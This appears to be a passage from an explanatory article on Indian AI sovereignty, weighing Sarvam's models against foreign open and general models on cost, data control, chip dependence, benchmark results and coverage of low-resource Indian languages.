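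Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, told a Bengaluru conference in November 2026 that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", as it once exported cotton and imported cloth. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) also reports a wider fear that the United States and China could use access to AI as a bargaining chip. Raghavan has an interest in the argument, but he acknowledged that general models have improved in Indian languages.

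An organisation can get much of this control without a new model. If it runs Gemma on computers in India, its users' messages stay in the country and Google can't withdraw the downloaded copy. Sarvam now sells access to other developers' open models on Indian servers, and some critics say this departs from its purpose. The stronger argument for building a model is that foreign developers could stop releasing open ones, and India would then need people who know how to train one. India would still depend on foreign chips. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, reports that Sarvam uses about 2,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors.

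Cost is a stronger reason to choose Sarvam than quality. It charges 25 rupees (about $0.27 at 94 rupees to the dollar) per million output tokens, less than a third of the $0.85 Kanchwala gives for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The new model can also run on a single 96-gigabyte GPU when compressed. But the price may not reflect the full cost. The government subsidised 40% of the GPU cost of training the original model, and investors have put about $349 million into the company, which had revenue of 451 million rupees (under $5 million) last year.

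Another argument is that Indian developers can use local data. This hasn't yet given Sarvam an advantage in knowledge of India, since Gemma-4-31B beat its 105B model by more than ten points on IndicQuest v2's questions in Indian languages. Local archives and school textbooks may change that, but if they are openly available, foreign developers can train on them too.

General models such as ChatGPT and Gemini may close the gap first in the large Indian languages. Their developers have far more money than Indian companies do, and competing with those companies for users gives them a strong reason to improve. Dhruvaraj cites estimates that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India by May 2026, and that Indians spent about 1.13 billion rupees on it from April to June. That is two and a half times Sarvam's annual revenue. Much of the work that improves a general model's reasoning in English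 also carries over to Hindi and Tamil.

NVIDIA co-wrote the October comparison, which included its own models. It also has a financial interest in other developers' models, since it invested $75 million in Sarvam and sells chips to developers worldwide. Its best model led in several knowledge and reasoning tests but trailed Gemma in translation and chat, so the results don't look skewed in its favour. AI4Bharat also has ties to Sarvam, whose other founder, Pratyush Kumar, co-wrote AI4Bharat's paper on the IndicCorp v2 corpus.

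The commercial argument for general models is weakest in languages such as Bodo, Dogri and Santali, which have few paying customers. It is just as weak for an Indian company, and Sarvam too concentrates on ten large languages. The Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen* promises models that learn from little data, for languages that global projects neglect. BharatGen's Param-2 is meant to cover all 22 Scheduled languages, and an independent test in the smallest ones would show whether public funding has produced a model that works in languages companies haven't served.
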